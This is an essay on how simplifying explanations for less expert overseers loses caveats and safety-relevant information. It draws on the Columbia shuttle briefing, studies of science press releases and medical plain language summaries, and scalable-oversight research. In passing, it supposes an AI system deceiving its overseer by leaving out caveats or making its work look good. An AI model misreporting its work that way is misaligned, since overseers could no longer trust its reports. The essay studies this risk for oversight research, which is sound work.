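# How simplifying explanations for less expert overseers can drop safety-relevant information

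## What gets lost when an expert explains something to a less expert overseer?

People who approve or reject technical work often cannot check it themselves, so they rely on what an expert tells them. A hospital manager hears an engineer's account of a faulty scanner, and a software buyer reads an AI system's account of code it wrote. These accounts usually need to be simplified, which means rewritten so that a less expert reader can follow them, whether or not they become shorter. Simplifying can make a sound decision possible, but it can also remove the doubt or warning that should have determined the decision. The investigation of a 2003 spaceflight accident shows how this can happen within a couple of hours.

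### The Columbia briefing

On the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch. The foam breached the heat protection on the leading edge of the left wing, according to the investigators' summary published by Spaceflight Now. The shuttle broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

Cameras had recorded the strike, so NASA knew of it while Columbia was still in orbit. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, worked to estimate the damage. They had no close images of the wing and relied on Crater, a tool that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. At 7 a.m. on 24 January, contractor staff presented the findings to Don McCormack, manager of the Mission Evaluation Room.

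The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one slide from that briefing, with comments by Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting information. The slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Tufte points out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, but a reader could easily take the title for good news about the wing. Below the title were eleven short statements in a hierarchy of six levels. Only the last line gave the volume of the foam, which was 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The engineers were applying Crater to an object 640 times larger than the pieces in its test data (later analysis put the ratio at 400). Tufte suggested that a better title would have included the phrase "irrelevance of two models".

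The engineers stressed at the briefing that many uncertainties remained, but concluded that their limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight. An hour later McCormack summarised the forty minutes of material in three minutes, without charts, for the Mission Management Team, the managers who ran the flight. He said that the tiles might have significant damage and that the thermal analysis did not indicate a potential burn-through. He added that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it hit and the angle. He did not say that the foam was far outside the test data. The chair, Linda Ham, answered, "No burn through, means no catastrophic damage", and asked whether the remaining damage would mean replacing a tile. McCormack agreed. Nobody requested a technical paper. By 8:59 a log entry gave the "bottom line" as no apparent safety-of-flight issue, and the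 official minutes of the meeting did not mention the strike.

The slide was only one of the causes. Managers had cancelled a request for military images of the wing two days before the briefing, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan writes in *NASA Revisited* that they decided "without adequate data" that the damage was only a repair issue. The engineers had also considered adding a slide that asked for images, but dropped the idea. The caveat at the bottom of the slide concerned tiles, whereas the fatal breach was in the wing's leading edge, which is made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels, so a manager who understood the caveat would not have learned where the hole was. But she would have learned that the reassuring analysis rested on tests that hardly applied, which was a strong reason to get the images.

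### From the full information to the decision

The case has four stages: the full information, the explanation, the overseer's understanding and the decision. Full information includes whatever the expert knows about the limits of the work, such as the range of the tests behind a model, so it can still leave the expert uncertain. According to the board's findings, which Spaceflight Now also published, the information available during the Columbia mission was adequate to determine what the foam had done to the tiles and the panels.

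Details can be lost between any two stages. McCormack's oral summary left out the test range. The slide included it, but where a reader might not take it in. People can also understand a danger without acting on it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged from e-mails of 22 January that senior managers had correctly identified how serious a foam strike could be, but did little to follow through. A clearer explanation does little to help overseers who already understand the danger.

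In AI, an overseer is the person or weaker model that judges an AI system's work and decides what happens next. The Mission Management Team had the same role with its engineers. Its members knew a good deal about shuttles, but expertise is relative to the question at hand. The less expert overseer may be a layperson whom a company pays to rate a chatbot's medical answers, a cryptographer reading a biology protocol, a manager with three minutes for the item, or a smaller and cheaper AI model that reads a stronger model's output and decides whether to raise an alarm.

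Safety-relevant information is any detail that could change the overseer's decision when a wrong decision would cause serious harm. The ratio of 1,920 to 3 is such a detail, unlike the slide's inconsistent ways of writing "cubic inches", which Tufte also criticised. The same fact can be safety-relevant for the managers weighing a request for images and a technicality for the crew that will replace tiles after landing, because the two groups make different decisions. Omitting a safety-relevant detail matters more when the danger it indicates is more likely or more severe.

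AI researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, meaning how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor could not fully check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the task as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills, and studies it with an arrangement called sandwiching. The researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the result only at the end. Until then, the non-experts have no straightforward way of knowing whether any of their decisions is correct.

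In a simplified version of this experiment, Bowman and colleagues had ten participants, five on each of two question sets, answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. Participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. So people can gain a good deal from an explainer that knows more than they do, even if they can't fully trust it. But Bowman and colleagues scored participants against an answer key, and correct exam answers don't show whether a warning would have reached them.

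AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, similarly assumes that the model has more expertise than the human raters and any AI assistants helping them. It also predicts that people who audit suspicious AI activity will often be unfamiliar with the code. Researchers don't yet know how much the overseer's expertise changes the effect of an explanation. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review, finds evidence that uncertainty statements affect people's reliance and accuracy, but lists how these effects vary with user expertise and the stakes of the task as an open question.

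### Four kinds of loss

A text can lose information in several ways. Four of them matter most for safety decisions, and the Columbia record has an example of each.

- A caveat left out. A caveat is a statement that limits a claim, such as its scope, its conditions or the weakness of its evidence. McCormack told the managers that the engineers had used Crater, "their official evaluation tool", and did not tell them how far the foam lay outside its test data.
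- Certainty inflation, in which a rewrite states a claim with more certainty than its source did, often by removing a hedge such as "may" or "suggests". An analysis that "does not indicate" a potential burn-through became, in Ham's reply, "no burn through".
- Overgeneralisation, in which a rewrite extends a finding to more people, cases or times than the source supports. Ham had asked by e-mail on 22 January whether managers could say that no foam loss of any kind endangers a flight, and one engineer's answer began with a capitalised "NO".
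- Risk information left out. Anyone who relied on the official minutes of 24 January would not have known that there was a debris strike to worry about.

These kinds of loss overlap. "No burn through" is more certain than the analysis was, and it omits the conditions under which the analysis held. The kinds are still worth distinguishing because a check for one can miss another. A reviewer who looks only for missing hedges will find nothing wrong with minutes that never mention the hazard. Researchers who compare scientific papers with press releases and news stories have counted changes of these kinds in many texts.

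None of this requires a false statement. Suppose an engineer writes, "We used the standard model. It tends to overpredict damage. It shows no burn-through." On the engineers' own account, all three sentences were accurate. A fact-checker checking each one separately would pass them all, but the reader would still come away with a false belief about how safe the wing was. Certainty inflation and overgeneralisation can produce false statements. Ham's "no burn through" was a fair summary of what the analysis had predicted, but it was false if Ham meant it as a statement about the wing.

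Information can also be lost without any intention to mislead. In 2004 Lord Butler reported on British intelligence about Iraqi weapons and on the public dossier that the government had drawn from it. He called it a serious failing that the dossier left out the intelligence assessments' warnings about how thin the evidence was (PBS, 2004). Readers may have thought there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed, in Butler's words as reported by RFE/RL. His committee found no evidence of deliberate distortion. It did find that the government's wish for a document to support its policy had put a strain on the committee that drew up the dossier, and such pressure can produce the same text as deceit would.

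An AI system trying to mislead its overseer could leave out the same caveats that an honest explainer drops for simplicity, and the overseer may be unable to tell the difference. The two cases need different remedies, because asking for the missing caveats may work with an honest explainer and fail with a deceptive one.

### Why the overseer does not notice

To notice that something is missing from an explanation, a reader has to know what should be there, and a less expert overseer lacks that knowledge. Ham did follow up on 24 January by asking McCormack what he meant by significant tile damage, and he answered with the depth of tile that might be gone. To find the real weakness in the analysis, she would have had to ask what sizes of debris Crater's test data covered. She would probably not have thought of that question unless she already knew that debris size affected how far Crater could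 be trusted.

*Wrong, but Useful*, a 2013 interview study of infectious disease modelling, describes the same difficulty. One person who used such models wanted assurances about the quality of the data and wanted the modellers not to make assumptions. The modellers regard assumptions as unavoidable, since every model simplifies. The user's requests therefore could not have revealed the important uncertainties, and the user appears to have left it to the modellers to test quality.

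Telling the overseer about every uncertainty does not solve this either. According to *Fostering trustworthy information*, users of scientific knowledge can struggle to tell which uncertainties have consequences for policy and which are mostly academic. Someone therefore has to choose which uncertainties to pass on, and usually only the expert can do that.

Overseers who cannot judge an explanation's content judge its source instead. *Uncertainty in and around biophysical modelling*, a 2020 article about models in agriculture, calls this assessment "by proxy". It describes looking at the presenter's qualifications, motives and trustworthiness as reasonable when only specialists can fully assess the facts. Ham did this when she relied on Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert who had told her he did not believe there was any burn-through. AISI notes that people can also judge an expert's trustworthiness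 from the tone, confidence or crispness of a message, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. Such signals may well help when they reflect what the expert knows. Simplification makes them less reliable, because removing hedges makes a text sound crisper and more confident than the analysis behind it.

Overseers learn of their mistakes from outcomes slowly, if at all. In a sandwiching experiment, experts catch the mistakes at the end, but a working overseer seldom has such a check. Vaughan records that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission. NASA repeatedly defined the problem as an acceptable risk, and each safe landing made a thin assessment look adequate.

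An engineer did notice a gap in the Columbia summary. Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, wrote on 26 January that Ham had probably come away believing that all the analyses were complete, when one serious case had still been open. McCormack corrected the impression at the next day's meeting, but the correction changed nothing. By then the engineers had also finished that case, with the same reassuring result.

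### Uncertainty absorption

March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, call this process uncertainty absorption. A member of an organisation draws conclusions from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusions without the evidence. The recipient cannot see how well the evidence supports the conclusions and has to rely on confidence in the person who drew them. That person gains influence over the decision, whether or not anyone intended it.

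The effect builds up when several people pass a report along. McCormack heard the explanation at 7 a.m. and gave his own at 8. Each new summary starts from the last one, so a doubt omitted at one step stays missing unless somebody goes back to the original work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed the same tendency at NASA, where people abbreviated and simplified information more as it moved up the hierarchy, and weak signals could disappear entirely from memos and presentations.

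Absorption also happens between equals, and an organisation would get little done if everyone re-examined all the evidence. But an equal can ask for the evidence and repeat the inference. A less expert overseer may gain nothing from the full test records if they can't tell that the tests provide little information about this piece of foam. The expert therefore has to state this limit explicitly and explain how it affects the decision.

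## Where do caveats disappear between research papers, press releases and news?

The Columbia briefing is one unusually well-documented case. Science news provides thousands of smaller ones, because a finding often appears in three public texts: the research paper, the press release that a university or journal sends to journalists, and the news stories. Each rewrite is meant for readers who know less about the research than the previous audience. Researchers can compare the three texts to see at which step a claim grew stronger or a caveat disappeared.

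Studying news stories alone cannot show where caveats disappear. Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention Highlighted in Google Health News*, found misleading presentation of results in 88% of 130 health stories, but did not determine whether the problem came from the papers or the journalists.

### Comparing a claim with its source

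*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. Coders checked the texts by hand for advice to change one's behaviour, causal claims based on correlational research, and claims about people based on studies of animals, cells or simulations. Correlational research might record who drinks wine and who develops cancer, but it does not assign anyone to drink wine, so it usually cannot show that wine causes the cancer.

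The coders rated each claim on a scale, which had seven levels for causal claims. The bottom two were for texts that made no statement about a relationship or said there was none. The other five ran from "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". The coders compared the strongest statement in the paper's abstract and discussion with the main statement in the title and first two sentences of the release or story. A release that scored higher than its paper counted as exaggerated. Each set of texts took three to four hours. A second coder repeated about a quarter of the work, and the two agreed 91% of the time.

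This method measures how far a release's wording departs from the paper's, not whether the paper was right. If a paper already overstates its evidence, a release that repeats the claim is not counted as an overstatement. If a paper is too cautious, a release that justifiably words the claim more strongly is. Some steps on the scale may also mean nothing to readers. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, note that readers do not consistently rank "might", "linked to" and "associated with" by strength, though they see "can cause" and "causes" as stronger. Ignoring the lower steps, a reanalysis of the 2011 releases found causal overstatement in 19% of them, compared with 33% on the original scale. Other researchers have since automated parts of the comparison.

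### From the release to the news

Sumner and colleagues found that when a press release contained an exaggerated causal claim, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. The odds of exaggeration were about 20 times as high with an exaggerated release (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 51). They were 56 times as high for claims that extended animal findings to humans and 6.5 times as high for advice.

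Two later studies used nearly the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) coded 534 press releases from leading journals such as the *Lancet* and *Nature*, also issued in 2011. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) coded 348 releases from the same 20 universities, issued in 2014 and 2015. Each percentage below covers only texts in which that row's kind of exaggeration could occur, so the rows on causal claims leave out experiments.

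| Source of releases | Kind of exaggeration | Releases containing it | News containing it when the release did | News containing it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Universities, 2011 | Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Universities, 2011 | Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| Journals, 2011 | Causal claims | 21% | 80% | 26% |
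| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Causal claims | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Animals to humans | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The pattern for causal claims is much the same in all three samples. For advice, the pattern disappears in the last sample, possibly because of how exaggeration is defined. Bratton and colleagues give the example of a study that links chocolate with a lower risk of disease. If a press officer adds a warning not to overindulge, the coders have to count it as exaggeration because the paper doesn't contain that advice. The results on advice are therefore weak evidence about lost caution.

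The counts behind the table also give a rough estimate of where the exaggeration began. In the 2011 university sample, 92 stories on correlational research came from releases with exaggerated causal claims, and 81% of those stories, about 75, were exaggerated. Another 169 stories came from other releases, and 18% of those, about 30, were exaggerated. So roughly seven in ten exaggerated stories repeated an exaggeration already in the release. For the journal releases, the same calculation gives a little over half. Fewer of those releases contained exaggeration, and journalists added more of their own.

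Knowing the research well evidently did not ensure a cautious summary of it. Scientists and press officers usually draft university releases together, and Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists, who approve the text before it goes out. Scientists tend to be less involved in journal releases, yet those contained less exaggeration than the university releases.

### Losses before the release

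Some caveats disappear even earlier. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, followed 70 medical trials from paper to press release, and 41 of them into the news. They looked for "spin", meaning reporting that, intentionally or not, emphasises the benefit of the treatment being tested. For example, a conclusion might focus on a favourable subgroup of patients when the main result was not statistically significant.

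Yavchitz and colleagues found spin in the conclusions of 28 of 70 trial abstracts and in 26 of the 28 matching press releases. Among the other 42 trials, only seven releases contained it. For the trials that reached the news, they found spin in 17 abstracts, 19 releases and 21 stories, so the releases and stories added little to the spin that researchers had already put in their abstracts. In 2020, Bratton and colleagues found something similar in correlational research, where about 40% of the 168 papers they examined already made causal claims.

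Yavchitz and colleagues also tested how the releases affected readers' judgment. Pairs of assessors read either the full papers or the releases and rated whether patients should get the treatment. Those who read the papers rated 54% of the treatments beneficial and 26% neutral, compared with 79% and 3% for those who read the releases. Most of the treatments that seemed neutral in the papers seemed beneficial in the releases, while the share that assessors rejected barely changed, from 20% to 18%. Some of the gap may be due to different pairs reading the different texts, and agreement on what counted as spin was only moderate. Still, of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a simplified account changed an overseer's decision.

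### Which caveats survive

A text can keep its claims at the right strength and still omit the caveat that explains their limits. Because caveats are rare, Sumner and colleagues studied them in 2016 by combining the journal and university data, which gave them 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories. Only 14% of the releases on correlational research had a caveat about cause and effect, such as a sentence saying that people with high vitamin D levels may simply be healthier. Of the releases that gave explicit advice, 15% had a caveat about it.

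When a press release included a caveat about a causal claim, 46% of news stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not. For advice, the figures were 47% and 8.5%. The abstract gives odds ratios of 9.6 for advice and 9.5 for causal claims, while the results section gives 9.5 for advice and 7.6 for causal claims. Both sets show a strong association, but those in the results section fit the percentages better.

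The data did not support the fear many scientists and press officers have that caveats put journalists off. Among releases with causal claims, 63% of those with a caveat led to at least one news story, compared with 47% of those without. Among releases with advice, the figures were 48% with a caveat and 56% without, a difference well within the range of chance. Caveats were no more common in releases with exaggerated claims than in others, so writers were not using them to balance strong statements. A reader therefore cannot judge from a caveat whether the headline is exaggerated.

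The coders looked for caveats in the releases and the news but not in the papers, so these figures do not show how many were lost between paper and press release. Still, 14% is low, because a caveat about cause applies to nearly all correlational research. When a release did include a caveat, more than half of the news stories left it out. Journalists sometimes added one of their own, but not often enough to make up for the releases that had none.

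### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work suggests that the step where most is lost depends on the kind of claim. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* (Albergaria, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared papers, press releases and stories in six newspapers from 1996 to 2024. Speculation that life exists beyond Earth increased most between releases and stories, appearing in 14.6% of papers, 22.9% of releases and 47.4% of stories. Speculation about conditions suitable for life increased most between papers and releases, with figures of 22.8%, 47.6% and 56.6%. Claims about how much a result mattered for the search for life were most common in the releases.

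In one of their examples, a claim changed meaning twice, though nobody invented a fact. A paper on the planets around the star TRAPPIST-1 concluded that planets d and e were the most likely of them to be habitable. The press release opened by saying that scientists had identified two planets as "most likely to be habitable", without the comparison. The *Guardian*'s headline then called two planets "very likely habitable". The paper had only ranked the planets, and the highest-ranked ones may still be unlikely to be habitable. Added speculation doesn't always distort, though, because readers who aren't specialists need to be told why a small planet in a star's habitable zone is interesting.

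Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, studied 61 university releases on chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease found in people with repeated head impacts. They reported stronger causal language in 39 releases than in the matching abstracts. Their method is much cruder than hand-coding. They gave two points to words such as "cause", "increase" and "effect", one point to words such as "suggest", and none to "associated", regardless of what the words referred to, then averaged the points. The largest gap in the sample depends on a single scoring word in the release. The reviewers also knew who had written the texts, and eight releases scored as clearly more cautious than their abstracts. The result is consistent with the earlier studies but is weak additional evidence.

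The intended audience may also matter. Fiscutean and Rosu used a dictionary of uncertainty markers to score coverage at the start and the declared end of the COVID-19 pandemic. Early on, science-focused publications used these markers more often than general-interest media. By the end, general-interest media had returned to their pre-pandemic levels, while science-focused publications still scored high. This is consistent with writers leaving out more uncertainty for less expert readers. However, the two kinds of outlet also differ in staff and choice of stories, and counting words does not show whether a story has less uncertainty than its source.

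### Changing the release to see whether the news changes

All of these studies are correlational, so they can't show that exaggeration in press releases causes exaggeration in the news. An exciting finding might lead a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate in the same way independently. In that case, correcting the release would not make the news story more accurate.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this with a randomised trial. Nine UK press offices sent the team health-related releases shortly before issuing them, and 312 releases entered the analysis. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested wording that matched the headline and main claims to the evidence, using "may" or "linked to" for correlational research. For another, they suggested an explicit statement about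 whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions, and a control group received only a trivial one, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. Coders who did not know which group each release was in then examined 2,257 news stories.

An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as the researchers randomised them, regardless of whether the press offices used the suggestions. In this analysis, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence in the groups assigned to receive suggestions about claims, compared with 52% in the others. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it came mainly from the releases assigned to both changes. The suggestions had no detectable effect on the main claims in the stories, which matched the evidence in 62% and 60% of cases respectively. Explicit statements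 about cause appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had intended to add them to the press release and in 10% otherwise, a difference that could also be due to chance.

The groups were too similar for a sensitive test. Many press offices were already writing more cautiously, and they accepted only about 60% of both the suggested changes to main claims and the proposed statements. Among releases on observational studies, 91% made suitably cautious main claims in the groups with suggestions, compared with 82% in the groups without.

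Adams and colleagues therefore also compared the releases by what they contained when they went out. This is an as-treated analysis. It differs from a per-protocol analysis, which would have kept only the releases that followed their assigned treatment. The researchers did not carry one out, because it would have left too few releases. The as-treated differences were much larger:

| Outcome in the news | Intention-to-treat: with and without the planned change | As-treated: with and without the feature in the release |
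|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| Explicit statement about cause | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

The as-treated figures lose the benefit of randomisation, because a press office that accepts a caveat may also handle different research or deal with more careful journalists. The trial therefore gives experimental support for a small effect on headlines, but its larger figures are correlational. A causal link is still plausible, because journalists work from press releases and an explicit statement almost never appeared in a story unless the release contained one. Neither analysis found that cautious claims or explicit statements reduced coverage.

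Press offices can change their practice without a trial. Bratton and colleagues found causal overstatements in 28% of releases in the first half of 2014 and in 13% a year later, after the first study by Sumner's group had attracted wide attention. The publicity may have caused the drop, or 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. The rate in news stories fell from 30% to 20%, which was not statistically significant. But the fall was close to what Bratton and colleagues would expect if about 70% of stories repeat an overstatement when the release contains one and about 15% add one when it doesn't. On those assumptions, the drop in releases would lower the rate in the news only from about 30% to 22%.

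### What readers do with a caveat

Caveats that reach the news can change how confident readers think the researchers are. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) gave online participants short science stories with and without caveats. Participants rated the researchers' confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. A sentence saying that more research was necessary lowered the ratings by about 14 points, and a caveat that also gave the reason lowered them by about 19. Caveats did not make the stories less interesting or harder to follow.

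In their second experiment, the researchers tested nonsense caveats, which began with a phrase such as "One caveat to the findings" but did not limit the findings at all. One reported that testosterone had also increased activity in a certain brain area. These caveats lowered perceived confidence by about 6 points, while the same material had no such effect when it was introduced as an exciting development. Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if many readers will not understand it. But the result also means that readers responded to the label even when the content was irrelevant. An overseer who cannot judge a caveat may do the same, so an explainer could appear careful without disclosing anything useful.

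In another experiment, 29 journalism students chose which press releases deserved coverage. Adding caveats had no detectable effect on their choices, though working editors might decide differently. The experiments tested whether people understood an explanation, but none tested whether a caveat changes what people do, such as whether they stop taking a medicine, or whether they remember it later.

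### How far the comparison with AI explanations goes

Like the scientists and press officers, an AI system that explains its work to a less expert overseer knows more than its reader and decides what to leave out. Later summaries then leave out the same information, as happened at NASA, so anyone who checks those summaries has to go back to the original work, as the coders did with the papers.

Universities compete for attention, and Sumner and colleagues blame exaggeration on a culture of self-promotion and the time pressure on journalists. Some press officers and researchers told Bratton and colleagues that they described animal studies in human terms to avoid drawing attention to their animal laboratories. This kind of exaggeration fell from 36% to 21% of the relevant releases between the two university samples, after many UK institutions had committed to openness about animal research.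 An AI system reporting to its overseer doesn't need to attract press coverage or hide an animal laboratory, although it may have other reasons to make its work look good.

Simplification could cause some of the loss even when writers aren't trying to win headlines. Sumner and colleagues suggest that small exaggerations may arise when writers try to use simpler, more direct language and fewer words per sentence. If so, the same would apply directly to AI explanations. But hand-coding captures the content of a text, not the writer's reasons, so these studies cannot separate the effect of simplification from that of seeking headlines. Summaries written for patients are a better place to look for the effect of simplification, because they have less to do with winning headlines.

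A news story also has to serve many readers who face different decisions, or none, while an AI system often reports to an overseer about a specific action awaiting approval and can select the caveats that matter for that decision. But a news story's readers include experts who can object in public, and a private report to one overseer gets no such scrutiny. When NASA announced the discovery of bacteria that could supposedly live on arsenic, other scientists disputed the claim on blogs and social media, and it was eventually refuted.

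Finally, an overseer can ask an AI system as many questions as time allows, whereas newspaper readers cannot question the author. The journalists in these studies had this advantage too, since they could read the paper or call the scientists. But in the trial, when the press release did not explain whether the study could show cause and effect, fewer than 1% of news stories did. Like Linda Ham at the Columbia meeting, a journalist with little time and no reason to suspect a gap is unlikely to ask about it.

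## What do plain language summaries leave out, and how do they change their readers?

A plain language summary summarises research or a technical document for readers without training in the field. Cochrane, a non-profit organisation that reviews medical evidence, has published thousands of them, and European law requires them for clinical trials of medicines.

### Cochrane's summaries

A Cochrane review gathers the studies on a medical question and judges what they show together. Most of Cochrane's translation teams translate only the plain language summary, so for many readers it is the only version in their own language. In February 2013 Cochrane issued a standard for these summaries with 14 items, 12 of them mandatory. A summary should be about 400 words long, and no more than 700, and should avoid words such as "efficacy". It should describe the people studied and report the quality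 of the evidence using GRADE, a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is. Its key messages should agree with the full review.

Jelicic Kadic, Fidahic and colleagues (2016), in *Cochrane plain language summaries are highly heterogeneous with low adherence*, checked 1,738 summaries published over the next two years. None met every item they measured. Of the 1,562 summaries whose reviews included at least one study, 91% gave the number of studies and 77% the number of participants, but only 56% addressed the quality of the studies and 15% gave details of the population. Without those population details, a reader can't tell that a result comes from trials in adults and may not hold for a child.

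Only 11 summaries met the GRADE item. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the reviewers seem to have counted mentions of GRADE, and a writer can say that the evidence is weak without naming the system. Lack of space does not explain the gaps, since the average summary had 319 words, about 80 fewer than recommended, and the shortest had three sentences.

The audit did not cover the item on agreement with the full review, because nobody can judge that from the summary alone. It can therefore show what the summaries omitted but not how often they altered a claim. Cochrane reviews routinely assess the quality of the studies they include, though, so most of the summaries that didn't mention quality probably left out an assessment that was in the full review.

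*Self-care for anxiety and depression*, a smaller comparison, gives more direct evidence about harms. It examined 22 Cochrane summaries. Ten did not mention harms, although two of these came from reviews that had found no studies. Another six said only that information on harms was missing or limited, and omitted the numbers and types of events that the studies did report. The other six discussed adverse events, and one described the treatment as effective but potentially dangerous. The sample is small and covers one field. Half of the summaries were also difficult enough to be best suited to college graduates, so their writers had left out risk information without making the text easy to read.

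Cochrane's writers rarely overstate findings the way press officers do. *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries* sorted 4,360 summaries by their conclusions and found that 80% had no conclusive message. In 53%, the writers gave no opinion on the treatment or an unclear one. *Conclusiveness, readability and textual characteristics of plain language summaries* (Bralić, Mijatović and colleagues, 2024) classed 8.4% of 8,638 Cochrane summaries as conclusive, compared with 17.8% of 163 summaries from two organisations outside medicine. A machine-learning tool sorted the Cochrane texts and experts sorted the others, which may explain some of the difference. A summary without a conclusion can hardly overstate one, but it can still omit a harm, and it gives little help to a patient who has to decide about treatment.

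### One illness at several reading levels

Comparing versions of the same material shows more closely what happens to a claim. *PlainMedScale* (Brocai, Papagno and Ohta, 2026) collects medical articles written for different kinds of reader, including passages on the causes of appendicitis. The professional edition of the MSD Manuals, a medical reference work, states that appendicitis "is thought to result" from a blockage, typically caused by an overgrowth of lymphoid tissue and occasionally by hard stool. The consumer edition states that the cause is "not fully understood" and that a blockage "probably" starts the process. This wording keeps the uncertainty and arguably makes it clearer, but the edition's list of possible blockages leaves out lymphoid tissue, the most typical one.

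In the simplest version, on the website of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), appendicitis is "often" caused by something stuck in the appendix, such as undigested food or hard stool. The professional text lists this as only an occasional cause. However, the NHS writers were not rewriting the MSD article and may have relied on other evidence.

Neither change should affect what a patient with stomach pain does. The danger that an untreated appendix can burst matters much more. Both MSD editions mention it in their passages on causes, but the NHS passage does not, though the warning may appear elsewhere on the website. Brocai and colleagues regard omission as an inherent part of simplification and argue that a text's function determines which omissions are acceptable. Their findings also show that a simpler text can contain more safety-relevant information than a harder one. Two simpler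 German sources told readers when a symptom needs medical attention, whereas MSD's patient articles offered little practical guidance.

### What European law requires

The EU Clinical Trials Regulation requires the sponsor of a trial, usually a company or research institution, to provide both a technical summary of the results and a summary for laypersons. The regulation's annexes, published on the EU's legal website EUR-Lex, set out the contents of each. The lay summary has ten required elements:

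- the trial's title and identification numbers
- the sponsor's name and contact details
- where, when and why the trial took place
- who took part, and who was eligible
- the medicines used
- adverse reactions and their frequency
- the overall results
- comments on the outcome
- any follow-up trials planned
- where to find more information

The technical summary must also include a statement of limitations and caveats that covers possible bias and imprecision, but the lay list has no such item. A sponsor could mention a limitation in the comments on the outcome, but could also cover all ten elements without mentioning any limitations. The European Commission proposed changes to the regulation in December 2025, and a working document from the Council of the European Union leaves both lists unchanged.

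The law protects information about risks better than it protects caveats, because it requires lay summaries to include adverse reactions. The technical summary covers the broader category of adverse events, which are any medical problems that occur during treatment. An event counts as a reaction only if there is a reasonable possibility that the medicine caused it. Reporting only reactions spares lay readers a long list of unrelated colds and headaches, but it also makes them depend on somebody else's judgment about cause, which they cannot check.

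*Summaries of Clinical Trial Results for Laypersons* (2018), official guidance from the expert group on clinical trials, advises sponsors to keep each summary as short as possible, focus on "unambiguous, factual information" and make it readable from about the age of 12. It asks them to include safety data that are important to the overall results. It also warns that a series of simple, correct sentences may together explain little or nothing.

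Some of its model sentences themselves leave out a caveat. It suggests describing a difference that is not statistically significant as "likely to be by chance". But a non-significant result means only that the data do not rule out chance. In a small trial, a real increase in a serious side effect can easily fail to reach significance, and patients would then read that it was probably a coincidence.

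Another example is non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The guidance explains that the new treatment may be somewhat less effective. Its model text first says that such a treatment should work "as well or almost as well", but then reports the result as "not different or at least not worse", without mentioning the margin. The writers evidently understood the caveat but left it out of the sentence readers are most likely to remember.

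Advice on lay summaries is mostly about wording. *Recommended characteristics and processes for writing lay summaries of healthcare evidence* reviewed 79 guidance documents and found that the most common recommendations were to avoid jargon (78%) and to cut complex words or long sentences (60%). However, a later European guideline tells sponsors to take particular care when communicating risk, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

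No published audit appears to compare European lay summaries with their technical counterparts. *Optimizing Development of Plain Language Summaries of Clinical Trial Results* (Doralt, Keohane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the drug company Takeda prepares and reviews its summaries, but it is not such an audit. The closest check is a 2022 assessment of the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, reported in DIA Global Forum's *Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*. It found that result listings typically included adverse events but not adverse reactions, and omitted whether the trial had met its goals. Those listings are not lay summaries, so the finding is weak evidence about compliance in Europe.

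### What readers gain

Plain language summaries help people understand research. *Video abstracts and plain language summaries are more effective than graphical abstracts* measured people's comprehension and how well they thought they had understood. Both were higher with plain language summaries or videos than with the published abstracts, for people in scientific and non-scientific careers.

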